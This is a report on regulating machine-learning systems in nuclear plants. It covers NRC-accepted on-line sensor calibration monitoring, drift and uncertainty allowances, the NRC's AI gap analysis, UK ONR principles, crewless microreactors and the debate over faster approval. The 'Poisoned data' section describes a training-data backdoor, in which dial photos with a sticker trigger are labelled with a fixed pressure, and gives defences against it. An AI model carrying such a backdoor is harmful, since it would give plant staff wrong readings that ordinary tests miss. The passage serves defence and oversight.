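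A plant can check an advisory tool by asking it a fixed set of questions every morning and comparing its answers with approved ones. If an overnight change spoils 1 per cent of answers at random, a set of 200 questions has an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one spoiled answer. If the change spoils 0.1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent. If the plant runs a model with downloadable parameters on its own computers, the vendor no longer has access to the model, but the plant must maintain it.

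An assistant that looks up calibration tolerances can change even when its model is frozen, because its answers also depend on its document collection. When the manufacturer issues a new data sheet, someone has to add it and withdraw the old one, or the assistant may keep giving the superseded figure. The configuration baseline should therefore include the document collection as well as the model.

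### Poisoned data

An attacker who can add to the training data can build an error into the model. For example, they might add photographs of dials with a small yellow sticker, all labelled 15.5 megapascals. The model could learn to report 15.5 whenever the sticker appears and read every other dial correctly, so ordinary tests would miss the fault. The IAEA calls this a backdoor and treats it as a threat to integrity, meaning the accuracy and completeness of information.

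A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the plant approved it, but the file may already have contained poisoned data by then. The plant also needs to limit who can add data, record where each photograph came from, and have a second person check the labels as they arrive. Spot checks afterwards are weak. If 10 of 10,000 photographs are poisoned, a reviewer who examines 300 at random will miss all ten about three times in four. When someone does find a poisoned photograph, the plant can use the baseline to identify every version of the model that trained on it.

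## Sensor calibration monitoring: a learned model that regulators have assessed

The NRC's staff cite one precedent for machine learning in nuclear plants: on-line monitoring, in which a computer estimates what each sensor should read so that technicians recalibrate only the sensors that have drifted. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a status update for the agency, lists two "previous evaluations" of machine learning that inform the requirements for modern AI. Both concern on-line monitoring. They are a safety evaluation from July 2000 (ML003734509) and a multi-volume technical review, NUREG/CR-6895. "On-line" means that the data come from a running plant, although the model itself is normally frozen.

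Technicians traditionally calibrate every safety-related transmitter at each refuelling outage. The first volume of the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, which University of Tennessee researchers wrote in 2005, cites studies in which fewer than 5 per cent of channels needed any correction. Each calibration cost between $900 and $2,000. Unnecessary calibration can also leave a good transmitter badly set. A transmitter that drifts a month after calibration can stay wrong until the next outage, unless operators notice the drift when they compare channels.

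### Estimating what a transmitter should read

The method has four steps:

1. Developers train a model on records from a period when all the sensors were in calibration.
2. While the plant runs, the model takes the current readings from a group of sensors and estimates what each should be.
3. The computer subtracts each estimate from the reading. The difference is called the residual.
4. A decision rule flags any sensor whose residual is too large.

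The simplest estimate is the average of the redundant channels, which needs no training. Learned models can also use related measurements, such as temperatures and flows, usually in groups of fewer than 30.

Similarity-based estimation compares the current readings with stored examples. Suppose the model has stored five past states in which all four pressure channels agreed. Channel C has now drifted to 15.1 megapascals while A, B and D read 15.5. For each stored state, the computer sums the squared differences between the stored and current readings of the four channels to get d², and scores the similarity as 0.5^(d²/0.04).

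| Stored pressure, all channels | d² | Similarity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.2 | 0.28 | 0.008 | 3% |
| 15.3 | 0.16 | 0.063 | 24% |
| 15.4 | 0.12 | 0.125 | 47% |
| 15.5 | 0.16 | 0.063 | 24% |
| 15.6 | 0.28 | 0.008 | 3% |

The average of the stored pressures, weighted by these shares, is 15.4. C's residual is therefore −0.3, and the other three channels each have a residual of +0.1. The largest residual correctly identifies C as the faulty transmitter, but it understates the drift by a quarter, and the three healthy channels show small errors, which engineers call spillover. A plain average of the four readings would have given the same result. Similarity-based estimation is more useful when the group includes quantities other than pressure, because the stored states record how the quantities vary together. A larger group also usually reduces spillover.

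The best-known version is the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), from Argonne National Laboratory. It also allows for the stored states being similar to one another:

weights = (AᵀA)⁻¹(Aᵀx)

estimate = A × weights

Here x is the list of current readings, and each column of A is a stored state. A proprietary similarity score replaces ordinary multiplication inside the brackets.

An auto-associative neural network is trained to reproduce its own inputs. The readings pass through a middle layer with fewer units than there are sensors, so the network can reproduce them well only if they follow the patterns in the training data. For example, a single unit can represent four pressure readings that always agree. If one sensor then drifts, the network cannot reproduce the disagreement, and its estimate for that sensor stays closer to the other three readings than the drifting reading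 does.

According to the NRC's technical review, MSET needs only one pass through the training data, and an automated system can build a model in minutes. A neural network may take days to train, and the result varies with its random starting weights. Both methods can give unstable estimates when the inputs are highly correlated, as redundant sensors are, unless developers constrain the solution.

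### From a residual to an alarm

MSET's usual alarm is the sequential probability ratio test, which accumulates evidence over successive readings. If σ is the normal noise in the residual and m is the smallest shift worth catching, each new residual r adds

(m/σ²) × (r − m/2)

to a running total. For a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000, the alarm sounds when the total passes 6.9. With σ and m both at 0.05 megapascals, a steady residual of 0.05 adds 0.5 each time and sounds the alarm after 14 readings, provided the noise in successive readings is unrelated.

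Such a test can detect drifts too small to matter for safety, so the plant uses two wider limits to decide what to do with the transmitter. If the drift is below the first limit, the transmitter stays in service. If it is between the two, technicians calibrate the transmitter at the next outage. If it is beyond the second, the plant must declare the channel inoperable at once.

### What the NRC accepted in 2000

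EPRI sought generic approval with *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance* (Davis, 1998), which describes an averaging method and pattern recognition. *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report* (Olshan, 2000) records that the staff also heard a presentation on MSET. But their safety evaluation, which EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints in full, accepted only the general concept. The staff wrote that they had not reviewed or endorsed either algorithm, and they left the choice to the user.

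Under the accepted scheme, a plant calibrates at least one transmitter from each redundant group at every outage, plus any that the monitoring flags. No transmitter may go more than eight years without calibration. With four channels and 18-month fuel cycles, each transmitter's turn comes every six years. The plant formally checks the residuals every quarter. Comparators and other electronics in the cabinets keep their existing tests.

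The staff identified four weaknesses. The monitoring checks a transmitter only at the pressure where the plant happens to be running, its reference is an estimate, that estimate is not traceable to a national standard, and technicians inspect the equipment less often. They accepted these weaknesses because checks would be more frequent, the channels were redundant, some calibrations would continue, and the plant would account for the extra uncertainty. They also set 14 conditions, several of which match the criteria for safety systems:

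| Criterion | What the staff required |
|---|---|
| Independence | Isolation between the monitoring equipment and the safety channels |
| Defence in depth | Confirmation that the plant still has coordinated protection against instrument failure |
| Accuracy | High confidence that drift stays within the allowance in the setpoint calculation |
| Verification | Verified and validated software, and a full test with signals of known accuracy before first use and before each scheduled check |
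| Configuration control | Procedures that control the software and the algorithm |
| Quality assurance | Appendix B for all the engineering work, although the monitoring equipment is non-safety-related |

The staff also wanted the technical specifications to include the limit for declaring a channel inoperable, so changing it would require a licence amendment. EPRI proposed putting the limit in the quarterly procedure instead. For configuration control, EPRI defined the model to include its signals, settings and training data, which is close to what a baseline for any learned model needs to include.

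### How the model's error uses up the drift allowance

The trip setpoint already allows for some transmitter drift. On-line monitoring has to fit its own errors into that allowance, so the setpoint does not move. EPRI works through an example in percentages of the transmitter's range. The setpoint calculation allows 0.5 for calibration accuracy, 0.2 for test equipment and 1.0 for drift, or 1.7 in total. The model's uncertainty is 0.25, and another 0.25 covers the fact that the plant runs at one pressure. The largest acceptable residual is

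√(1.7² − 0.25² − 0.25²) = 1.66

For a transmitter that measures from 12 to 18 megapascals, this limit is 0.10 megapascals. If the model's uncertainty were 1.5, the limit would drop to 0.76, and at 1.7 there would be no room for drift. With a less accurate model, engineers therefore send more healthy transmitters for calibration, but the protection margin stays the same as long as they know how inaccurate the model is. The 0.25 in the example was illustrative, because Argonne had not yet finished its uncertainty analysis of MSET.

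Quarterly checks reduce the limit further because a transmitter can keep drifting until the next check. Under the NRC's technical review, a plant with an 18-month cycle could use only 15/18 of the drift allowance, which lowers the limit in this example to 1.49.

Subtracting squares gives a lenient limit, 1.66 per cent, because it treats the errors as random and unrelated. Spillover is neither, since it consistently hides part of the drift. In the four-channel example, C's residual reaches 0.10 megapascals only after C has drifted by 0.13. Simple subtraction would be safer where errors could add up, and would lower the limit to 1.20 per cent.

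The allowance for running at one pressure is necessary because the plant operates at 15.5 megapascals but the trip has to work at 16.5. A constant error is the same at both pressures, but an error equal to 1 per cent of the pressure above 12 megapascals is 0.035 megapascals at normal pressure and 0.045 at the setpoint. EPRI based its allowance on about 6,700 calibrations from 18 plants. The staff would not extend it automatically to instruments outside that study. They also excluded sensors that normally read at either end of their range, unless a plant could justify including them, because a failure can look like a normal reading. A flow meter on an idle emergency pump, for example, reads zero whether it works or has failed low.

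### All four transmitters drifting together

If all four pressure transmitters drift from 15.5 to 15.1, their average also drifts to 15.1, so every residual is zero even though the reactor would trip late. The staff relied on calibration at each outage to catch this, because comparing even one transmitter with an outside standard can reveal a drift they all share.

EPRI's calibration study found no tendency for redundant transmitters to drift as a group. The NRC's technical review notes one known case, at Millstone Unit 3 in 1987, when oil leaked from the sealed modules of a group of pressure transmitters and they all drifted in the same direction. The plant stayed within its design limits. The review adds that traditional calibration would not reveal a shared drift before the next outage either, so averaging is no worse in this respect.

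A model that also uses other kinds of measurement can detect an error shared by all the pressure transmitters. The pressuriser, the tank that regulates coolant pressure, contains boiling water, whose temperature depends on pressure. At 15.1 megapascals, water boils about 2 °C cooler than at 15.5. If all four transmitters read 15.1 but the thermometer still shows the boiling point for 15.5, at least one reading is wrong. However, a similarity model that gives all five sensors equal weight would estimate a pressure near 15.2 megapascals, leaving the largest residual on the accurate thermometer. Engineers would know that the sensors disagreed, but might replace the thermometer first.

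The technical review was meant to help NRC reviewers judge such methods, but its foreword states that the agency does not endorse any of them. *On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Extension* (Hines, 2009) explains that the review's second volume analyses neural networks, kernel regression (which averages stored examples by similarity) and MSET, and that the third applies them to plant data to test their assumptions. The precedent is therefore an approved concept and a detailed study of learned methods, but neither document approves a particular learned model.

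### Approvals and plant use up to 2026

US plants made little use of the 2000 approval. The Department of Energy's *AMS Corporation* (2018), a summary of a research award, reports that the industry found a few of the 14 conditions too restrictive and expensive. The French utility EDF, by contrast, had regulatory approval by 2005 and was using a form of averaging to monitor all 54 of its nuclear stations, according to the NRC's technical review.

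The next US approval went to AMS, an instrumentation company. NRC staff audited the company's supporting documents and asked for more information. In August 2021, the NRC accepted the company's method for extending transmitter calibration intervals. AMS has since reported licence amendments for six reactors and applications for 11 more. It estimates that a typical large pressurised water reactor can avoid about 100 calibrations per fuel cycle, which would save $90,000 to $200,000 per cycle at the prices given in the technical review.

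It is unclear whether AMS's method involves a learned model. The company describes it as statistical analysis of transmitter data stored in the plant computer, which could mean averaging or something more elaborate. AMS also supplied the monitoring at Sizewell B in Britain, and says formal approval came in 2005. A speaker in Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience* said the task was to quantify the additional uncertainty to the regulator's satisfaction and show that risk did not increase. That argument can be made whether or not the method uses a learned model.

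Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) argues for learned models by comparing pattern recognition with four kinds of averaging on a real drift in a steam generator level transmitter. The transmitter drifted towards the average of its group, so it seemed to improve when compared with that average. For example, if four transmitters normally read 50, 46, 50 and 54 and the second drifts to 50, the average rises to 51 and the second transmitter's deviation from it shrinks from 4 to 1. The pattern recognition model kept estimating the correct level, which exposed the drift.

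But a simpler method can catch this too. If engineers record that the second transmitter normally reads 5.3 below the average of the other three, its expected reading stays at 46 and the full drift of 4 is visible. Westinghouse tested this method as well, but the public version omits much of the comparison. The correction of 5.3 comes from data, so this average is technically a learned model with one parameter per transmitter, but a regulator could check it by hand.

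### Which features carry over to other uses

The staff could accept the concept without examining an algorithm because of how the plant would use it:

| Feature | Calibration monitoring | Diagnosis | Control | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong output cannot directly block a trip | Yes | Yes, if it only advises | Yes, if protection is separate | No |
| Time to check the output | Weeks or months | Minutes to weeks | Seconds or less | Usually none |
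| Independent check of the answer | Calibration against a standard | Inspection, sometimes | The plant's response, after the event | Real demands are too rare |
| Similar conditions in training and use | Mostly | Often not for rare faults | In normal operation | Often not |

Isolation was necessary but not sufficient, because a wrong estimate could still leave a drifting transmitter in service. The staff therefore applied safety-grade quality assurance to the engineering work. The continuing calibrations seem to have mattered most, because they limit how long an error can last and do not depend on anyone understanding the model. This approach is practical because drift is slow; a check every few months would be useless for a fault that develops in minutes.

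Diagnosis of slow faults is the closest application to sensor calibration monitoring. If a model's output indicates wear in a pump bearing, technicians can inspect the bearing before anyone relies on the diagnosis. During an accident, operators may have to act on a model's diagnosis of which pipe has broken before anyone can check it, and the plant's records probably contain no similar event.

A learned controller's mistakes appear only after it has acted, so the case for accepting it depends on separate protection. A model inside the protection system cannot rely on that separation. Its designers could still allow for its error in the setpoint margin, as in calibration monitoring, but they would need an error figure that holds during an accident, and they cannot get one from years of steady operation at 15.5 megapascals.

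## Whether the existing rules are enough

The NRC accepted on-line monitoring under rules that nobody had written with learned models in mind. There are three main positions on whether those rules will do for other uses, and each has its own premises:

- Apply the existing criteria as they stand. Criteria such as independence describe what a system must achieve, whatever it is made of. A frozen model is software, so the software criteria apply, and a plant should not use a model that cannot meet them.
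- Add guidance. The criteria are sound, but applicants and reviewers do not know what evidence from a learned model would satisfy them.
- Change the rules. Some rules rest on assumptions that no longer hold, for instance that a person is always at the controls.

The third position has two opposed camps. One wants extra requirements for learned models, and the other wants fewer requirements for the whole industry.

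The network whose pressure estimate levels off at 16.2 megapascals breaks an existing criterion because its estimate is inaccurate at higher pressures, so reviewers need no new rule to reject it. But they will find the fault only if somebody tests the network above 16.2 megapascals or asks which pressures the training data covered. Guidance could include that question, so this example supports the second position.

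### Seventy-one guides with potential gaps

In June 2023, the NRC began to check whether its regulations and guidance could accommodate AI. The resulting report, from October 2024, covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The contractor, Southwest Research Institute, found potential gaps in 71 of the guides. The gaps fall into eight categories, which Lamb, in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, lists. Each raises practical questions:

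| Category | A question it raises |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | If a guide assumes that a person takes a step, may a model take it? |
| Special computations | May a network replace an accepted physics calculation? |
| Preoperational and initial testing | Which tests does a model need before the plant starts up? |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Must a control room protect its occupants if there are none? |
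| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | How often should staff check a model that does not wear out but can go out of date? |
| Software for critical applications | Do training data count as part of the software? |
| Radiation safety support | Who checks a model's estimate of a worker's dose? |
| Miscellaneous, including training and human factors | How should operators practise for a model's errors? |

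A potential gap in a guide does not mean that the guide forbids AI. The NRC calls the framework "generally sufficient", which is consistent with finding potential gaps in 71 guides, at most about one in seven. But the count does not measure how serious the gaps are, and a gap in a guide on safety software could affect every learned model in a protection system. "Sufficient" also means only that reviewers could handle an application, and a learned model could still fail the review.

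The contractor recommended new guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. It also suggested running a pilot programme and looking at other federal agencies, such as those for medicines and aviation.

A staff working group responded in September 2025. According to Dennis, it discussed nine options and preferred five: a technical report, a research information letter, interim staff guidance, a desk guide for the staff, or one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It considered four less desirable:

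- revising the existing guides one by one
- relying on consensus AI standards
- leaving the regulations and guidance unchanged
- starting a new rulemaking

The group therefore ranked the first and third positions below the second. It based the ranking on the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology in the nuclear sector, so the order could change as either develops. Another argument against rulemaking is that it is slow. The NRC did not propose to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 until the edition was seven years old, and a rule about neural networks that took as long would be of little use.

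The argument for new guidance is that, without it, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete. The group recommended starting with specific topics, such as on-line monitoring or cybersecurity, and letting each part of the agency choose its own form of guidance. For example, an inspector might need a desk guide that would be useless to someone writing a security plan.

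Progress since then has been slow. In November 2025, the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed further development of the framework among the agency's plans for the next 12 months. On a page last reviewed on 5 November 2026, the NRC still treats updates to its guidance as future work. No regulatory guide for learned models appears to have come out in between, so the unchanged framework that the working group marked down is the one that applicants face. (The page now says "SI", for "super intelligence", because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to stop saying "AI", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported.)

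The agency is also working with French and German organisations on a framework for evaluating language-processing tools. The American part concerns software that classifies reports of events at plants. The project may teach regulators a good deal about learned models, but the tools are for their own work, not for use in a plant.

### Why standards have not filled the gap

Relying on consensus standards would be the usual approach, since US law already incorporates an IEEE standard for safety systems, but the contractor found that existing AI standards do not readily address the gaps. In *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), Adelard likewise judges AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessment.

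IEC TR 63468, on AI in nuclear instrumentation and control, is a technical report, a type of IEC publication that gives information but sets no requirements. A plant therefore can't claim to comply with it as it can with IEC 60880. The IAEA's 2025 publication on deploying AI is similarly limited, because it offers practical advice and is not one of the agency's safety standards.

Many lists of principles for trustworthy AI also exist, covering qualities such as transparency, accountability and human oversight, but Adelard finds very little discussion of how to apply them to an actual system. "The model should be transparent" becomes useful only when someone turns it into a claim that evidence can support or refute, such as "an operator can see which two gauges the estimate depends on most". Adelard adds that a system may satisfy every principle and still be unsafe.

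*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier Adelard study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), points out a weakness in older software standards too. They recommend more techniques for more critical systems, but little theory connects a technique to the reliability it produces. The experts who wrote the standards relied on experience with earlier systems and seldom recorded their reasons, so nobody can follow their reasoning to work out an equivalent set of techniques for a neural network. This is also a problem for the first position, because applying a standard "as it stands" to a new technology requires knowing what each technique was for.

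### The UK's principles

UK nuclear law mostly sets goals. The owner of a plant must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and show this in a safety case. ONR's inspectors judge the case using the Safety Assessment Principles, which are mainly guidance rather than legal requirements.

The 2021 study of whether those principles suit machine learning found them strong, but concluded that the guidance beneath them needs interpretation. For example, owners must understand their safety systems, which could mean being able to explain why a model gave a particular output or to predict what it will do with a new input. According to the study, neither was feasible for most commercial AI products at the time. For a pressure network with five inputs, verifiers can now prove limits on the output across a range of inputs. This comes close to predicting what the network will do with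 a new input, but doesn't explain why it gave a particular output.

A plant owner must also be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise and accept work done by others. The study found that an owner can meet this requirement for equipment whose inner workings nobody can follow.

The UK's two-part assessment of safety software, by production standards and independent checks, caused more difficulty. The study found three ways to read it:

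| Reading | What good production shows | What independent checks show |
|---|---|---|
| Two full cases | The software is fit for purpose | The same, by different means |
| One case and a probe | The software is fit for purpose | Whether the suspected weak points are sound |
| Process and product | The developers worked well | The software is fit for purpose |

Suppose a network passes 30,000 well-chosen simulated demands, but there is no settled standard for training it. Under the second reading, the production evidence has to support the main claim, and it probably can't. Under the third, the tests support the main claim, and the developers only have to show that they worked carefully. The same evidence could therefore be enough under one reading but not the other, which is a good argument for clearer guidance.

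ONR is revising the principles. It published a draft on 27 July 2026, closed the consultation on 18 September and aims to publish the final text in December (ONR, *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026*, 2026). The consultation document replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", to include programmable chips as well as software (ONR, 2026). The new term would presumably cover a frozen network.

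ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) addresses AI directly in its section on writing safety cases. An owner who uses AI to generate part of a case should check that the result suits its purpose, and tell readers if AI substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR also used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the principles.

In *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026), regulators and nuclear companies discussed two proposed uses of machine vision and found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with ONR's existing framework. ONR (2026) then announced that the industry could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within that framework.

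The exercise is weaker evidence than the announcement suggests. The participants discussed concepts rather than finished safety cases, and one aim of the project was to accelerate the use of AI. ONR states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application. The exercise does support the narrower claim that UK law contains no outright obstacle to these two uses.

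Adelard's 2026 report is more cautious about the industry's progress. It updates a 2021 route map and places the industry early in Phase 1, the research meant for the first one or two years. Adelard would start with models that have minimal effect on safety, continue with those that simple equipment can keep within limits, and consider safety-critical uses last. The report also extends the regulators' four-region chart to cover whether anyone would notice a failure. A model with a minor effect on safety counts as low risk if its failures are obvious, but as medium risk if its wrong answers look plausible. Adelard thinks AI may not be feasible for some safety-critical functions, because restrictions tight enough to make it safe could remove its advantage over conventional equipment.

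### One model under two regimes

Lawyers call rules prescriptive if they specify what a plant must have or do, and goal-setting if they specify the result and let the owner choose how to achieve it. US rules are more prescriptive than UK ones, but the difference is one of degree. Many of the US general design criteria are goals, and the NRC can authorise an alternative to IEEE 603 that provides an acceptable level of quality and safety.

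A network could improve each channel's pressure estimate by taking the median of readings from all four divisions. In the US, this design conflicts with the independence requirement, so the designer has to change it or obtain an authorised alternative. Under the UK's draft principles, inspectors should seek an overall balance of safety rather than rigid compliance with each principle. The owner could argue that correcting drift is worth the extra connections, but would still have to show that no faulty reading could block several votes at once. The argument would probably fail, since an external monitor can find the drift without those connections.

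Goal-setting rules can also be stricter. The owner of a US plant may use a fire-watch camera if it satisfies the plant's fire protection programme and the rules on changes. In the UK, the owner must also consider whether the plant could reasonably be made safer. UK law requires an improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it sets no fixed ratio. If adding a heat sensor would cost £20,000 and avert expected harm valued at £8,000, the cost is 2.5 times the benefit, and the owner may well have to install the sensor even though the camera works as promised.

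| | More prescriptive | More goal-setting |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks a specific criterion | The owner redesigns it or asks for an alternative | The owner argues that the result is equally safe |
| The model meets every specific criterion | The review is largely complete | The owner must still consider reasonable improvements |
| No criterion fits the model | Reviewers extend existing criteria by analogy | Inspectors judge the evidence directly |
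| The main risk | Reviewers check the wrong things carefully | Inspectors differ about how much is enough |

The UK approach does not require rewriting the rules for each technology, but guidance is still needed. Owners usually demonstrate ALARP partly by following recognised good practice, and little exists yet for learned models. ONR expects good practice to develop over time. Until then, it suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate while a plant commissions an AI system and begins to use it. For example, operators could still read every dial when a plant introduces an AI gauge reader, and move to spot checks only after some months of results.

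### Reactors without a crew

Some rules cannot be adapted by interpretation alone. US regulations require a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a power reactor is running, so a reactor with nobody on site needs either an exemption or a new rule. The NRC's microreactor licensing proposal of May 2026 addresses autonomous operation, so it is the best current example of the third position.

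Autonomous operation does not require a learned model. A conventional controller and fixed trip setpoints can run a simple reactor, and the criteria for both are well established. Removing the crew is a harder problem, because it removes a layer of defence. In the earlier example, the pressure passes the setpoint without a trip once in 100,000 years. If operators would catch nine in ten of those missed trips, the plant is left unprotected once in a million years. Without operators, it is left unprotected once in 100,000 years. That may be acceptable for a small reactor with little fuel, because an accident would release far less radioactive material.

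A designer might propose replacing the operators with a learned model. The model would have to catch nine missed trips in ten, and demonstrating this would take only 29 failure-free demands. But those demands would have to resemble situations in which the trip had already failed, perhaps because several sensors were wrong, and not ordinary high-pressure events. A model that used the same sensors as the trip could pass 29 ordinary tests and still fail every time the trip did. Any rule that allows a model to take over the operators' role should therefore require separate sensors and tests under conditions in which the trip has failed.

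### The dispute over speed

People who want faster acceptance argue that delay also makes people less safe. ONR says AI could speed up the clean-up of old nuclear sites, where hazards remain until someone removes them. For example, 20 workers might each receive 1 millisievert of radiation a year from handling material that a robot with machine vision could handle instead. (A millisievert is a unit of dose, and most people receive a few each year from natural sources.) A three-year delay in approving the robot would then expose the workers to a total of 60 millisieverts.

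This argument is strong where the model replaces a hazardous job, but weak where it would replace a comparator that already works, such as one in a pressure trip, because keeping the comparator doesn't expose anyone to a higher radiation dose.

Supporters also argue that only use can produce the evidence regulators want. At the NRC's 2024 workshop, industry representatives asked for UK-style sandboxes for safety-related applications, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body, called for a flexible framework. Early use produces good evidence for gauge readers, which make thousands of checkable readings a day, but hardly any for a reactor trip, which a plant may need once in 10 years.

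Governments support faster adoption for economic reasons as well. In November 2025, the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended a programme to increase the use of digital technology, including AI. The government accepted this and the taskforce's other 46 recommendations in March 2026. In the US, a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk.

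Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) oppose this trend in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry. They argue that AI's demand for electricity has become a reason to fast-track reactors and weaken nuclear regulation. They criticise looser radiation standards, political pressure on the NRC and the use of generative AI to speed up licensing.

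One reply is that some requirements cost a lot and add almost no safety. ONR makes a version of this case in its draft, which raises the dose below which inspectors should stop asking for improvements. For a person off the site, that dose rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, and in certain faults from 0.01 to 0.1. ONR judges these risks so low that its inspectors' time is better spent elsewhere. The statutory dose limits stay the same. The increases are fivefold and tenfold, but 0.1 millisieverts is a small fraction of what people receive from natural sources.

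The new thresholds would do little for a learned model in a safety function. To benefit from them, an owner has to show that the risk is below the threshold, which requires a defensible failure probability. An 18-month deadline would also do little, because it forces the NRC to decide sooner without producing evidence about how a network behaves in an accident. Without that evidence, the agency can only refuse sooner or accept a weaker case.

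Guerra and Khlaaf's concern about AI-written licensing documents seems well founded, though it depends on how applicants use the tools. At the 2024 workshop, Microsoft presented software that generates application documents for small reactors. Supporters can reply that qualified people still review the result, and that a tool may find inconsistencies that tired engineers miss. But if reviewers have 2,000 hours for a 4,000-page application, they can spend 30 minutes on each page. If AI makes long applications easier to write and the applicant submits 12,000 pages, they have 10 minutes per page, and automation bias may make them less critical of text that reads well. Under ONR's proposed disclosure rule, reviewers would at least know which pages need the most attention, but a limit on length might help more.
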